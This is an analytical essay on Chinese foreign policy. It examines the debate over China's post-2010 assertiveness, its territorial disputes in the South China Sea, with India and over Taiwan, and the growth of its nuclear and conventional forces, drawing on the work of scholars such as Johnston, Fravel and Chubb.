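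His comparisons of similar situations are stronger evidence. Jerdén counts conduct as a change of policy only if China would have acted differently in the same situation earlier. For the trawler dispute he found a close match in March 2004, when Japan arrested seven Chinese activists who had landed on the same islands. During the first two days China made the same demand in both years, and its threats were slightly stronger in 2004. But Japan released the activists after two days, and China escalated most in 2010 later in the dispute than that. Jerdén therefore has to assume that China would also have escalated in 2004 if Japan had held the activists longer.

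Jerdén's work on the Yellow Sea shows that some analysts judged China's 2010 protest against far too short a record. They thought the protest was new because China had not objected when an American carrier entered those waters in October 2009. But one visit without a protest does not establish that China used to accept such visits. Jerdén could confirm only one other since the Korean War, in 1994, and it led to a tense encounter with a Chinese submarine.

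Jerdén added four cases to Johnston's seven:

- **The dollar.** China's central bank governor proposed in March 2009 that the world should gradually rely less on the dollar as a reserve currency. Chinese officials had raised the idea before, though never at such a high level.
- **The *Cheonan*.** Beijing did not blame North Korea for sinking this South Korean warship in March 2010. It had also declined to take sides after naval clashes in 1999 and 2002.
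- **The Nobel Peace Prize.** China froze political contacts with Norway after the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the prize in 2010. It had protested fiercely over the Dalai Lama's prize in 1989 and had since warned Norway against a similar choice.
- **The South China Sea in general.** China lengthened its annual fishing ban and sent the United Nations a map with an ambiguous line around most of the sea.

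He found no evidence of a policy change in eight of the eleven cases. In the other three (the arms sales, the dollar proposal and the South China Sea), he found only small changes of degree.

Old incidents are also harder to find than recent ones, which makes recent conduct look newer than it is. When China attacked Vietnamese forces in the Spratly Islands in 1988 and seized six reefs, the international media hardly noticed. Chubb tried to correct for this in *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes* by using Chinese chronologies written for officials and the yearbooks of Chinese maritime agencies. He found 132 occasions between 1970 and 2015 when China began or intensified an activity that strengthened its position in the South China Sea.

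China did so in all but four of those years, so growing assertiveness there was not new. But coercion became more frequent. Chubb counted 13 new or intensified coercive acts from 1970 to 2006, or about one every three years, and 19 from 2007 to 2015, or about two a year. The change in 2010 therefore looks sharp compared with 2005 but much smaller compared with 2008.

### How the claim spread

In April 2010 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese officials had told two senior Americans that the South China Sea was a "core interest", on a par with Taiwan and Tibet. The newspaper cited one unnamed American official. Such a statement would have been a major change, because it would have meant that Beijing had given up on negotiating over the sea. Jeffrey Bader, one of the two Americans, later wrote that no Chinese official at the meeting had said it. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state,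 recalled hearing the claim at a different meeting that May, but Johnston's sources knew of no record of it.

Johnston searched later coverage for the article's distinctive wording. He traced at least 36 per cent of American media reports of the claim, and 51 per cent of English-language blogs that mentioned it, to this one story. China's state news agency also repeated the claim. A Chinese official told Johnston in an interview that the foreign ministry was reluctant to deny it publicly for fear of seeming soft on territory. The repetition made the claim look well established but added no evidence for it.

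Commentators also tended to cite the year's disputes and leave out its cooperation, so they could not show that the balance between the two had changed. In 2010 China supported tougher United Nations sanctions on Iran and voted with the United States in the Security Council 98 per cent of the time. Hu attended an American nuclear summit in April, despite earlier hints that he would stay away because of the arms sales.

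Johnston's study partly shares this problem, because he took his seven cases from the commentators. Jerdén argues that these were the cases most likely to support the claim of a new assertiveness, so if China's policy did not change there, it probably did not change elsewhere. But commentators notice events that make news, and more frequent patrols attract less attention than an insult at a summit, even though they may matter more.

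Johnston attributes the idea's rapid spread mainly to online media and blogs. Jerdén also blames scholars, because several prominent specialists promoted it in newspapers and policy journals. He knew of no internationally known scholar who publicly rejected it in the Western media between 2009 and 2012. Qin, in *Continuity through Change*, describes a similar view among some Chinese writers, that Beijing had abandoned its low profile for "striving for achievements", though he argues that there was more continuity.

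Jerdén ended his study in 2010 partly because later Chinese conduct might be a response to policies that the belief itself had produced.

### The replies to Johnston

Chen and Pu (2014), in *Debating China's Assertiveness*, welcome Johnston's study but think he defined assertiveness too narrowly and underestimated the importance of the change. They distinguish offensive, defensive and constructive assertiveness. A state is defensively assertive when it answers a rival's new behaviour with confrontation, and constructively assertive when it does more to solve common problems.

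Jerdén found that commentators used "assertive" to mean opposition to the United States and its partners, which did not match Johnston's definition. They called China assertive for refusing to criticise North Korea, although the refusal imposed no new costs on anyone. Few did so in 2011, when China let the Security Council authorise intervention in Libya, which clearly imposed new costs on the Libyan government. Chubb adds that a definition based on threats leaves out activities such as building artificial islands, which can strengthen a state's claim without threatening anybody.

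A wider definition of assertiveness covers more of what China was doing, but it is less useful for judging China's aims, because almost any state becomes more active abroad as it grows richer.

Friedberg replied that the evidence of a shift was too strong to dismiss. He pointed to a brasher official tone, larger military exercises and, above all, greater willingness to use threats and shows of force in disputes off China's coasts. In his Senate testimony, *China's Recent Assertiveness*, Friedberg (2014) said that denials of a shift had become "increasingly difficult to sustain". In November 2013 China had declared an air defence zone over islands that Japan controlled. That December a Chinese naval vessel nearly collided with an American cruiser, and in 2014 China sent an escorted oil rig into waters claimed by Vietnam.

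### Conduct after 2012

Later events support Friedberg's view of the maritime disputes. The think tank CNAS (2014) argued that China's land reclamation marked a dangerous turn from earlier years, when Beijing had felt obliged to present its forceful moves as responses to provocation. But Johnston had already made an exception for these disputes, and he wrote that China's response to Japan's purchase of some of the disputed islands in 2012 would also meet his definition of assertiveness. China's conduct in 2014 can't prove that its diplomacy changed across the board in 2010, because that conduct could have had later causes, including the island purchase and Xi Jinping's rise to the leadership in late 2012.

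Chubb's data count against the popular account of when and why China became more assertive. China's coercion at sea began to rise in 2007, before the financial crisis could have made its leaders confident. The most assertive year in his record was 2012, with nine new or intensified acts, but the number then fell to an average of 5.3 a year from 2013 to 2015, close to the average of 5.1 for the whole period since 2007.

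Johnston also doubted that the crisis had changed the leadership's thinking. From mid-2009 Chinese think tanks debated whether American decline had created an opening, and those who said it had not were not losing the argument. He found no evidence that Hu, Xi or Dai Bingguo, the senior official for foreign policy, believed that power had shifted decisively. In December 2010 Dai published an essay, authorised by the leadership, reaffirming Deng's policy of avoiding serious conflict. But after such a year, Beijing had reason to publish a reassuring essay whatever its leaders believed.

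Friedberg thinks that many Chinese analysts and policymakers did see the United States in rapid decline. He says this changed China's "tactics and timelines" but not its long-term goal of displacing the United States in East Asia. His account fits Chubb's dates if the crisis sped up a policy that was already under way.

Each side was partly right. Johnston was right that 2010 did not bring a general break in Chinese foreign policy, and Friedberg was right that the hardening at sea was serious and would last. The natural test failed because the most important change began before its supposed cause.

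Chubb traces the 2007 change to decisions in the late 1990s to build the agencies and ships that would let China administer the waters it claimed. China prepared while it was weak and acted once it had the means, which gives some support to the view that it was waiting, at least at sea. But a government that sincerely believed those waters were its own would have built the same ships.

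## Territorial conduct: the South China Sea, the land borders and Taiwan

China pressures its neighbours at sea, but it has settled nearly all its land disputes, usually by giving up part of what it claimed. It has never offered to compromise on sovereignty over Taiwan.

### How China settled most of its disputes

In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), the MIT political scientist M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. China had settled 17 of them, 15 by compromise. The other two were Hong Kong and Macao, which Britain and Portugal agreed to hand over whole. China also offered compromises to India and Bhutan but reached no settlement with either.

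| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland | 3 | 0 | 2 | Taiwan |
| Land frontier | 16 | 16 | 14 | India, Bhutan |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 | Paracels, Spratlys, Senkakus |

China often settled its land disputes on generous terms. When the Soviet Union collapsed, China claimed more than 34,000 square kilometres in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. All three states were new and weak, and Tajikistan soon fell into civil war. China settled for less than a tenth of the land. In the Pamir mountains, it took about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed since the late nineteenth century. In 1960–61, it accepted 6 per cent of the land it disputed with Nepal and half of Mount Everest.

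These percentages can overstate China's concessions, because a government can inflate its claims and then drop them. The treaties themselves are better evidence. In the nineteenth century the Qing dynasty ceded almost 2 million square kilometres to foreign powers under what Chinese schoolbooks call the "unequal treaties". The People's Republic accepted the general boundaries in those treaties everywhere except Hong Kong and Macao. It then signed new agreements, some hundreds of pages long, that fixed most of its land borders precisely, which made the old claims harder to revive. Fravel wrote in Good Authority's *Mike Pompeo criticized China for not respecting its neighbors' territorial integrity* (2020) that Beijing had not reopened any of these settlements.

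China's reasons for compromising were less reassuring, because Fravel found that it usually did so when the Communist Party felt unsafe at home. In 1959 a revolt in Tibet left rebels in control of most of the region outside the main towns and roads, beside a border that China barely guarded. Neighbours could shelter or arm the rebels, so China had more to lose from quarrelling with them over remote pasture. Within a year it had reached preliminary border agreements with Burma and Nepal, and Nepal had allowed it to conduct limited operations against Tibetan rebels on Nepalese soil. China compromised again in the 1990s, when separatist violence broke out in Xinjiang. It gave up land in Central Asia, and Kazakhstan sent back suspected separatists and closed newspapers.

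China traded land for safety, as a security-seeking state would. But the safety was the Communist Party's, and the trade made sense because the state was weak in its own borderlands. It is much stronger there now. Fravel expected domestic insecurity to contribute less to compromise with India and Bhutan than it had elsewhere.

The six open disputes are therefore a poor sample of the 23. Taiwan is the hardest, since the party has tied its own legitimacy to national unification. The island disputes are difficult because maintaining a claim needs few troops and may one day bring oil, fish or a naval base, while the other claimants can offer little that would make the party safer at home. Fravel added that China's limited reach at sea made any concession there look weak. But China has not become more willing to compromise as its navy has grown, which suggests that this was not the main obstacle.

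In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, published two years later, Fravel found that China had also used force in six of the 23 disputes, mostly when its bargaining position was getting worse. It rarely used its military superiority to seize land. If this pattern holds, China is more dangerous when it thinks it is losing Taiwan than when it expects to win it eventually.

Fravel's main study covered the period up to 2005. Taffer, writing in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, argued that later developments justified a new look at China's approach to its territorial conflicts. Most of those developments were at sea.

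### The South China Sea

China makes two separate claims in the South China Sea. It claims sovereignty over four island groups, which People's Daily lists in *PLA conducts joint naval-air exercise around China's Huangyan Dao* (2026). It also claims "historic rights" in the surrounding waters, which Chinese maps mark with a nine-dash line that encloses most of the sea.

China's claim to the islands is old and about as strong as those of its rivals, but its claim to the waters is more revisionist. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China ratified in 1996, a coastal state has an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles, where it alone may exploit the fish, oil and gas. China's line cuts through the zones of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei and Indonesia.

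**Scarborough Shoal** is a reef about 120 nautical miles west of the Philippine island of Luzon. In April 2012 a Philippine warship found Chinese fishermen there with giant clams and coral, and two Chinese patrol ships stopped the Filipinos from arresting them. The stand-off lasted about two months, during which China also held up imports of Philippine bananas. In June the Philippine ships left, under what Manila believed was an American-brokered deal for both sides to withdraw. Beijing denied agreeing to one, and its ships kept control of the shoal. China had taken a disputed reef from an American ally without firing a shot, and had shown that it would now enforce a claim it already held.

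Between 2013 and 2016 China built more than 3,200 acres of artificial islands, or about 13 square kilometres, mostly in the Spratly Islands, according to DredgeWire's *China is dumping tons of sand in the South China Sea*. Three of the seven reefs it enlarged there now have long runways, hangars and deep harbours. In September 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the islands. By 2018 American officials were reporting anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on all three reefs. Chinese officials reply that defensive equipment does not count as militarisation. Fixed bases like these would be easy targets in a war with the United States, but in peacetime they let coast guard ships and fishing militia stay at sea for months, hundreds of miles from the mainland.

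In October 2025, China resumed dredging after a pause of several years, at Antelope Reef in the Paracels, a group it has held in full since 1974. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington project that studies satellite images, measured about 1,490 acres of new land there (*Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island*). By August 2026 China had finished the main landfill and had room for a 3,000-metre runway and a large harbour, according to Defence Matters' *China's Antelope Reef build-out creates new military hub in South China Sea*. Vietnam, which also claims the reef, called the work "completely illegal and invalid" (Radio Free Asia, *Vietnam protests China's development of disputed reef in South China Sea*, 2026).

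Vietnam has been building artificial land too. AMTI's *Keeping Score* puts Vietnam's total at about 2,771 acres, compared with 5,460 for China, and finds that Vietnam had seemed to be catching up in early 2025. China may have resumed dredging in response, which would make Antelope Reef a case of the security dilemma, or it may simply have wanted another base. Dredging alone doesn't show which motive China had, since Vietnam, a weaker state with no hope of dominating Asia, has done it too.

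**The 2016 award.** The Philippines took China to arbitration in January 2013. China refused to take part, but the Convention allows a case to go ahead without one of the parties. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled unanimously, as recorded in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016). It did not decide who owns the islands, which was outside its powers. Its main findings on the waters went against China:

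- Chinese fishermen had long used the sea, as had others, but the Permanent Court of Arbitration found no evidence that China had ever exclusively controlled its waters or resources.
- Any historic rights China did have were extinguished where they conflicted with other states' economic zones, according to the summary by ASIL, the American Society of International Law.
- None of the Spratly features could generate an economic zone of its own.
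- China had interfered with traditional Philippine fishing at Scarborough Shoal, as DW's *Court finds China in wrong in S. China Sea* (2016) reported.

Beijing declared the tribunal's ruling null and void. The ruling was binding, but the tribunal could not enforce it. China has since used its coast guard to press Vietnam over oil and gas exploration and to assert historic rights in Indonesia's exclusive economic zone.

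Great powers often reject rulings like this. The United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua brought at the International Court of Justice and rejected the 1986 judgment against it, so China's refusal doesn't show that it is unusually hostile to international law. But since the 2016 ruling, Beijing can no longer say that the status of its line is unclear. It has kept enforcing a claim that contradicts a treaty it joined, even though this has done some harm to its relations with Southeast Asia. China therefore meets the definition of a revisionist power, at least in the law of the sea.

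**Clashes with the Philippines.** Confrontations have since become more frequent and rougher. A Reuters chronology in AsiaOne's *Timeline* (2026) lists dozens of incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, many of them at Scarborough Shoal. In September 2025 Beijing approved a national nature reserve there. Six days later its coast guard fired water cannon at Philippine ships, and Manila said one person was injured. In March 2026 Manila accused a Chinese warship of aiming its fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at a Philippine vessel. In June the two navies had a confrontation that *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) describes as unusual.

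In July, the crews of a Chinese speedboat and a Philippine dinghy fought at Second Thomas Shoal (Dang, 2026, *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal*). Philippine troops live there on a warship that their navy ran aground in 1999 to hold the reef. The Philippine government said that a Chinese coast guardsman had hit one of its sailors on the head with a wooden baton. Four days later, Chinese ships fired water cannon at Philippine vessels near another shoal, in the third confrontation that week. Watson, Wright and colleagues reported this from on board a Philippine vessel (2026, *Chinese ship shoots water cannon at Philippine vessel with CNN crew*).

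Most of these accounts come from the Philippine government, which has a policy of publicising incidents, so some of the apparent increase comes from more reporting. Manila has also taken steps of its own, drilling with American forces near Scarborough Shoal in January 2026 and, in July, declaring baselines there (the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea). Chinese forces held exercises around the shoal the day after Beijing protested, and Global Times' *PLA conducts joint maritime and air drills around Huangyan Dao* (2026) presents them as a response. Still, ramming boats and beating sailors is risky when the United States has promised to defend the Philippines against armed attack. By using water cannon and batons, China stays just short of an armed attack, which suggests that it is managing the risk.

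In the latest clash, on 5 December 2026, a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at a large Philippine patrol ship that had approached a Chinese research vessel more than 100 nautical miles off the province of Ilocos Norte. ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026) notes that this was a relatively new area, closer to the Philippine archipelago than the usual shoals and reefs. According to Global Times' *Philippines conducts illegal law-enforcement within China's jurisdictional zone* (2026), Beijing said the ships were within 200 nautical miles of Taiwan and of Dongsha, an island that Taiwan holds. It did not base its justification on the nine-dash line. China's claim to Taiwan is old and the land it covers has not changed, but it already gives Beijing a reason to police waters off Luzon.

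### The border with India

China and India dispute about 125,000 square kilometres in the Himalayas. In 1960 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, offered a swap under which India would keep the eastern sector and China would keep Aksai Chin, a high desert in the west. China would have held about 26 per cent of the disputed land. Talks failed, and the two countries fought a war in 1962. Agreements in 1993 and 1996 stabilised the "line of actual control" that separates their armies, though the two governments have never agreed exactly where it runs.

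In the spring of 2020 Chinese troops moved forward at several points in the western sector, in Ladakh, and blocked Indian patrols. On the night of 15 June soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones, because the 1996 agreement restricts the use of firearms near the line. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths among its own troops. These were the first combat deaths on the border in 45 years. Each government then moved tens of thousands of troops to the area.

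Beijing has never explained the decision. Some analysts point to Indian road-building near the line and to India's reorganisation of Kashmir in 2019, which turned Ladakh into a territory ruled directly from Delhi. That explanation would fit Fravel's finding that China turns to force when its position is weakening. Others think Beijing saw an opportunity while India was struggling with the pandemic. *A Battle for 'Barren Land'* attributes the decades-long dispute over ground that both states consider barren partly to Chinese domestic politics.

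The armies separated in stages. They left the Galwan valley in July 2020, the shores of Pangong Lake in February 2021 and two more points by September 2022. In October 2024 the governments agreed on patrols at the last two, Depsang and Demchok, and direct flights resumed a year later. China gave up some of the land it had occupied, but several of the withdrawals created buffer zones where neither side patrols, some of them on land that Indian troops used to reach. China made a small gain on the ground but pushed India closer to the United States.

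The fighting is consistent with Fravel's observation that China leaves settled borders alone, because China never settled this one. But it shows that China will break interim agreements, which makes codes of conduct and hotlines less promising ways to manage the other open disputes.

Bhutan is an exception to the idea that China's land claims are fixed. In June 2020 China objected to international funding for a wildlife sanctuary at Sakteng, in eastern Bhutan, saying the land was disputed. The sanctuary had not come up in decades of border talks. This looks very much like a new claim against a country that could not resist it, though the area is small and Beijing may have wanted only a bargaining chip.

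### Taiwan and its two status quos

China has held large exercises around Taiwan for decades, but they became more frequent after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022. China responded to the visit by firing missiles over the island and closing areas of sea and airspace on all sides of it.

| Date | Name | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
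| August 2022 | No formal name | Pelosi's visit to Taipei |
| April 2023 | Joint Sword | President Tsai Ing-wen's meeting with Pelosi's successor in California |
| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | The inauguration of President Lai Ching-te |
| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Lai's National Day speech |
| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | Lai's description of China as a "foreign hostile force" |
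| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | An American arms package worth $11 billion |
| November 2026 | Unannounced | No single event; a regional summit in Shenzhen was due |

Every exercise up to December 2025 followed something that Beijing could present as a provocation. That supports the view that China is reacting, but the exercises required months of preparation, and a government that wants to rehearse can usually find a provocation to justify it.

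China broke the pattern in November 2026 with an unannounced exercise. A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had at one point massed more than 100 vessels from three regional commands, more than in Justice Mission, and that the forces practised attacks on other militaries and on cities (AsiaOne, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026). China described its aircraft carrier's part in the exercise as routine. In July, its maritime authority had given public notice of a much smaller exercise, closing an area off Fujian for two days of live firing (Zhang, *PLA conducts 2 days of live-fire drills in Taiwan Strait*, 2026), so China probably chose not to announce the one in November.

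China's reason for not announcing the exercise is less clear. If it wanted only to warn Taipei against independence, a public exercise with a stated grievance would work better. An unannounced one looks more like practice for war, but it also lets Beijing avoid a diplomatic row before a summit, and Taiwan was certain to notice it. The state press then made the warning explicit. People's Daily's *PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region?* (2026) carried an editorial promising that the army would "never hesitate to act" against separatism. On the same day, Xi gave a speech that urged peaceful unification and did not mention force.

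Both Beijing and Washington say they are defending the status quo in the Taiwan Strait. Beijing defines it as a legal position that there is one China, that Taiwan belongs to it, and that the civil war between the two sides has not ended. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, report that Chinese leaders think Washington is changing the status quo by tacitly supporting independence, upgrading quasi-official ties and in effect rebuilding a military alliance with the island. The United States has expanded its training of Taiwanese forces, which gives this view some support.

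Washington uses "status quo" to mean that Taiwan governs itself, and it holds that neither side should change this by force or without the other's consent. The United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but has never endorsed it, and it takes no view on the final outcome as long as the process is peaceful. Washington used to say that it opposed unilateral changes to the status quo, but the Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 says only that the United States "does not support" them.

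Another fifty years of separate government would preserve the status quo as Washington defines it, but Beijing would see its claim weakening. Xi warned in 2019 that the problem should not pass from generation to generation. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan declares independence, and also if the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. An American policy of keeping things as they are can therefore look to Beijing like a policy of permanent division.

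### Old claims or new ambitions

Some scholars interpret this conduct as old claims backed by a stronger navy. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* reprints the opening of a 2025 article by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, who conclude, largely from party texts, that China's aims are enduring and limited. They argue that almost all of Beijing's concerns date back at least to the Qing dynasty, and that its claims are either being resolved or staying the same. Scobell and He likewise describe Beijing as inward-looking and mostly reactive, driven by fear that the United States wants to break up China and end party rule.

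Fravel's findings support much of this. In 2005 he found that China had made no new territorial demands for two decades, even as its power grew rapidly. He also found that by 1951 it had already claimed all the homeland areas and offshore islands it still disputed, except the Senkakus. If China's territorial ambitions had grown with its power, it should have made new claims. Sakteng is an exception, but a minor one.

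Kang and his colleagues overstate their case when they say the rest of the region has agreed that Taiwan is Chinese. Most governments in the region recognise Beijing as the government of China, but hardly any have agreed that it may take Taiwan by force, and several, including Japan and Australia, chose wording that stops short of accepting its claim to the island.

The opposing view concentrates on how China pursues its claims. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), one reply to Kang's article argues that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance" have risen with its capabilities. The evidence since 2012 supports this too. China took over Scarborough Shoal, sent patrols into the waters of the Senkakus, built and armed islands, broke its agreements with India and surrounded Taiwan with larger and larger exercises.

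The two views are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because one concerns what China claims and the other how much it will risk to enforce those claims. Their supporters disagree about what a longer record of risk-taking implies. If China takes more risks because they have become less dangerous, its behaviour is mostly evidence of its capabilities, and it should stop when it has what it claims. If it takes them because it wants to push the United States out of Asia, the claims are only a convenient starting point.

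### Would China stop at Taiwan?

Several influential American writers believe that taking Taiwan would be a first step for China. Elbridge Colby, who became US undersecretary of defense in Donald Trump's second term, wrote in *The Strategy of Denial* (2021) that China could turn to targets farther away after subjugating Taiwan. He called the Philippines "a natural next target" and named Vietnam as another candidate. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, in *Danger Zone* (2022), called the Philippines an "even juicier target" than Vietnam.

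They argue that China wants to dominate Asia and that Taiwan blocks its way, because the island sits in the middle of a chain of American partners running from Japan to the Philippines. Once China held Taiwan, its submarines and aircraft would have open access to the Pacific, and the forces now aimed at the island would be free for other uses. American allies would also doubt Washington's promises, and China would then pick off the weakest of them.

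The second step is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on China's motives. Holding Taiwan would give even a contented China military options it lacks today, and its neighbours would have to plan for them because a later government could use them. But conquest might also leave China less able to attack anyone else for years. It would have to hold down an island of 23 million people, probably while under sanctions, as Japan and others rearmed in alarm.

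The last step is the weakest because it infers intention from opportunity. China has no claim to Luzon or the Vietnamese mainland, and it has not tried to annex land beyond its existing claims. But in 1979 it invaded Vietnam to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge government in Cambodia, captured several towns and left within a month. This precedent suggests that Vietnam has reason to fear a Chinese attack but much less reason to fear annexation.

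China could dominate its region without annexing its neighbors' territory. John Mearsheimer expects China to seek regional hegemony, as any great power would, but argues in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that it is unlikely to attempt large-scale conquest. The United States began as a small country on the Atlantic coast and had to expand across a continent before it could dominate its hemisphere, whereas China is already huge. A China that had taken Taiwan might demand that Manila close its bases to American forces and stop contesting the sea. This serious loss of Philippine independence is a far more plausible danger than an invasion of Luzon. Such pressure might begin with coast guard confrontations over economic zones, like the clash off Ilocos Norte.

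Taking Taiwan by force would still be revisionist, however old the claim, because the People's Republic has never governed the island, which has had its own government, army and currency for more than 75 years. Schweller judges states by how much they will sacrifice to gain what they lack, and China would have to sacrifice an enormous amount in a war over Taiwan. The war would also change the distribution of power in Asia and weaken the expectation that governments will not settle such disputes by force. Beijing's sincere belief that the island is its own would explain the war but would not make it a defence of existing arrangements, just as Argentina's sincere belief that the Falklands were Argentine did not make its 1982 invasion one.

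A Chinese attack on Taiwan would reveal little about what China wanted next. To take invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China's aims are unlimited. Suppose also that, given a good opportunity, a China with unlimited aims would attack Taiwan with a probability of 70 per cent, and a China that wanted only Taiwan would do so with a probability of 50 per cent. After an attack, the observer should raise the estimate from 30 per cent to 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.35), or about 38 per cent. The increase stays modest unless a China that wanted only Taiwan would be much less likely to attack than one with unlimited aims. That seems unlikely, because Taiwan is what both would want most.

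European history gives examples of both outcomes. Bismarck's Germany took Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871 and then demanded no more European territory while he was in office. Hitler said in September 1938 that the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. Many people in Britain believed him until March 1939, when his troops occupied Prague, an action that the goal of uniting Germans could not justify.

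China's equivalent of Prague would be a demand, backed by force, for land outside its established claims. Okinawa is one place to watch. Articles in Chinese state media questioned Japan's sovereignty over it in 2013 and again in late 2025, during a quarrel with Tokyo over Taiwan, though the Chinese government made no formal claim. A formal claim would be much stronger evidence of growing territorial ambition than another exercise around Taiwan or another collision at Scarborough Shoal.

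## The nuclear and conventional military build-up

China has more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2019 and has added missiles, warships and a second overseas base. A frightened state would buy many of the same weapons as an aggressive one, but some weapons are better evidence of a state's intentions than others.

### The figures since 2019

| Measure | 2019 or nearest year | Newest figure |
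|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | About 290 | About 620 (2026) |
| Silos in three new desert missile fields | None | 320 (2026) |
| Military spending | About $240 billion | $336 billion (2025) |
| Share of GDP | About 1.7 per cent | About 1.7 per cent (2025) |
| Warships and submarines | About 350 (2020) | More than 370 (2024) |
| Aircraft carriers | 1 until December 2019 | 3 (2025) |
| Overseas bases | Djibouti | Djibouti and Ream, Cambodia |

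The warhead numbers are estimates, because China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) cannot reproduce the Pentagon's figure of just over 600 from observable forces unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 of those silos with missiles, but commercial satellite images have not shown widespread loading. About a quarter of the estimated arsenal therefore depends on an assumption about what the silos are for.

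The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. American agencies have overestimated before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. Growth has also slowed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. China would have to add more than 75 a year to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030.

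The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that China's military spending rose by 7.4 per cent in 2025, to $336 billion. Beijing's published budget was about $250 billion, but it leaves out items such as the paramilitary police. The United States spent $954 billion. China's military spending has grown at about the same pace as its economy, so its share of GDP has barely changed. That share is little more than half the American share.

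China may nevertheless be buying as much military equipment as the United States. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, that China spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. That is about half of SIPRI's estimate of China's total military spending that year, so either China spends an unusually large share on equipment or the two estimates count different things.

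China has few overseas bases, while the United States has more than a hundred. China opened its base in Djibouti in 2017. The Pentagon now considers the facility at Ream operational, according to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025), though Cambodia denies that it is a Chinese base.

### Fear of losing the power to retaliate

A small nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would survive one. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), Fravel and Evan Medeiros called China's approach "assured retaliation" because it relied on being able to strike back rather than on matching its rivals' arsenals. Two American capabilities threaten that approach. Accurate weapons, including conventional ones, could destroy Chinese missiles before launch (strategists call this counterforce), and missile defences could then shoot down some of the remaining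 missiles.

Suppose China has 100 warheads that can reach the United States, and an American first strike destroys 90 of them. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. If it fires four at each incoming warhead and they work, it can stop 11 warheads, so none of the remaining ten gets through. If China has 400 warheads and also loses 90 percent of them, 40 survive and 29 get through. The loss rate is invented, and the interceptors have often failed in tests, but a cautious Chinese planner has to allow for the possibility that they work. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, later named Golden Dome, which would raise the number of warheads China needs.

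Even empty silos help protect China's missiles, because an attacker who can't tell which silos are loaded has to hit them all. Hitting each of the 320 new silos with two warheads would take 640, more than a third of the long-range warheads the United States keeps deployed. China also built the silo fields deep inland, which Kristensen and colleagues note is beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. One would expect this from a government worried about a conventional strike on its nuclear forces.

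*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China has always sized its arsenal to its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped expanding the force and making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that warheads need. This left it with almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Beijing began to see the United States as its main adversary, and Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force.

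China's decision to stop in the 1980s is the best evidence for this account, since a government that wanted nuclear weapons for status would have had reason to continue. But China was poor then and had other uses for the money.

The timing of the build-up is harder to explain. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) points out that Chinese experts had worried about missile defence and precision weapons for decades, yet their leaders did not respond with a large expansion. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, some 18 years before work on the silo fields began. A worsening relationship with Washington could explain the delay, as Zhang argues. However, China helped worsen that relationship, partly by building islands in the South China Sea, so its fear of the United States may be real but partly a result of its own ambitions.

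### Cover for aggression

Some American officials think China is building nuclear weapons so that it can use its conventional forces more freely. If China attacked Taiwan, the United States might threaten to use nuclear weapons, or China might fear that it would. China would have to take that threat seriously if its arsenal were vulnerable, but if it were certain it could destroy American cities in return, it might attack in the belief that Washington would not dare to escalate.

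The United States relies on this kind of threat to protect its allies. According to Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum*, Washington wants to deter conventional attacks on them, so it has avoided promising never to use nuclear weapons first. Its threat is credible only if an American strike might disarm the enemy, because otherwise a president would be risking New York to save an ally's capital. A secure Chinese arsenal would therefore weaken American promises in Asia even if Beijing built it purely out of fear. American planners have to worry about this effect whatever Beijing's motive, but it doesn't show why Beijing is building up its arsenal.

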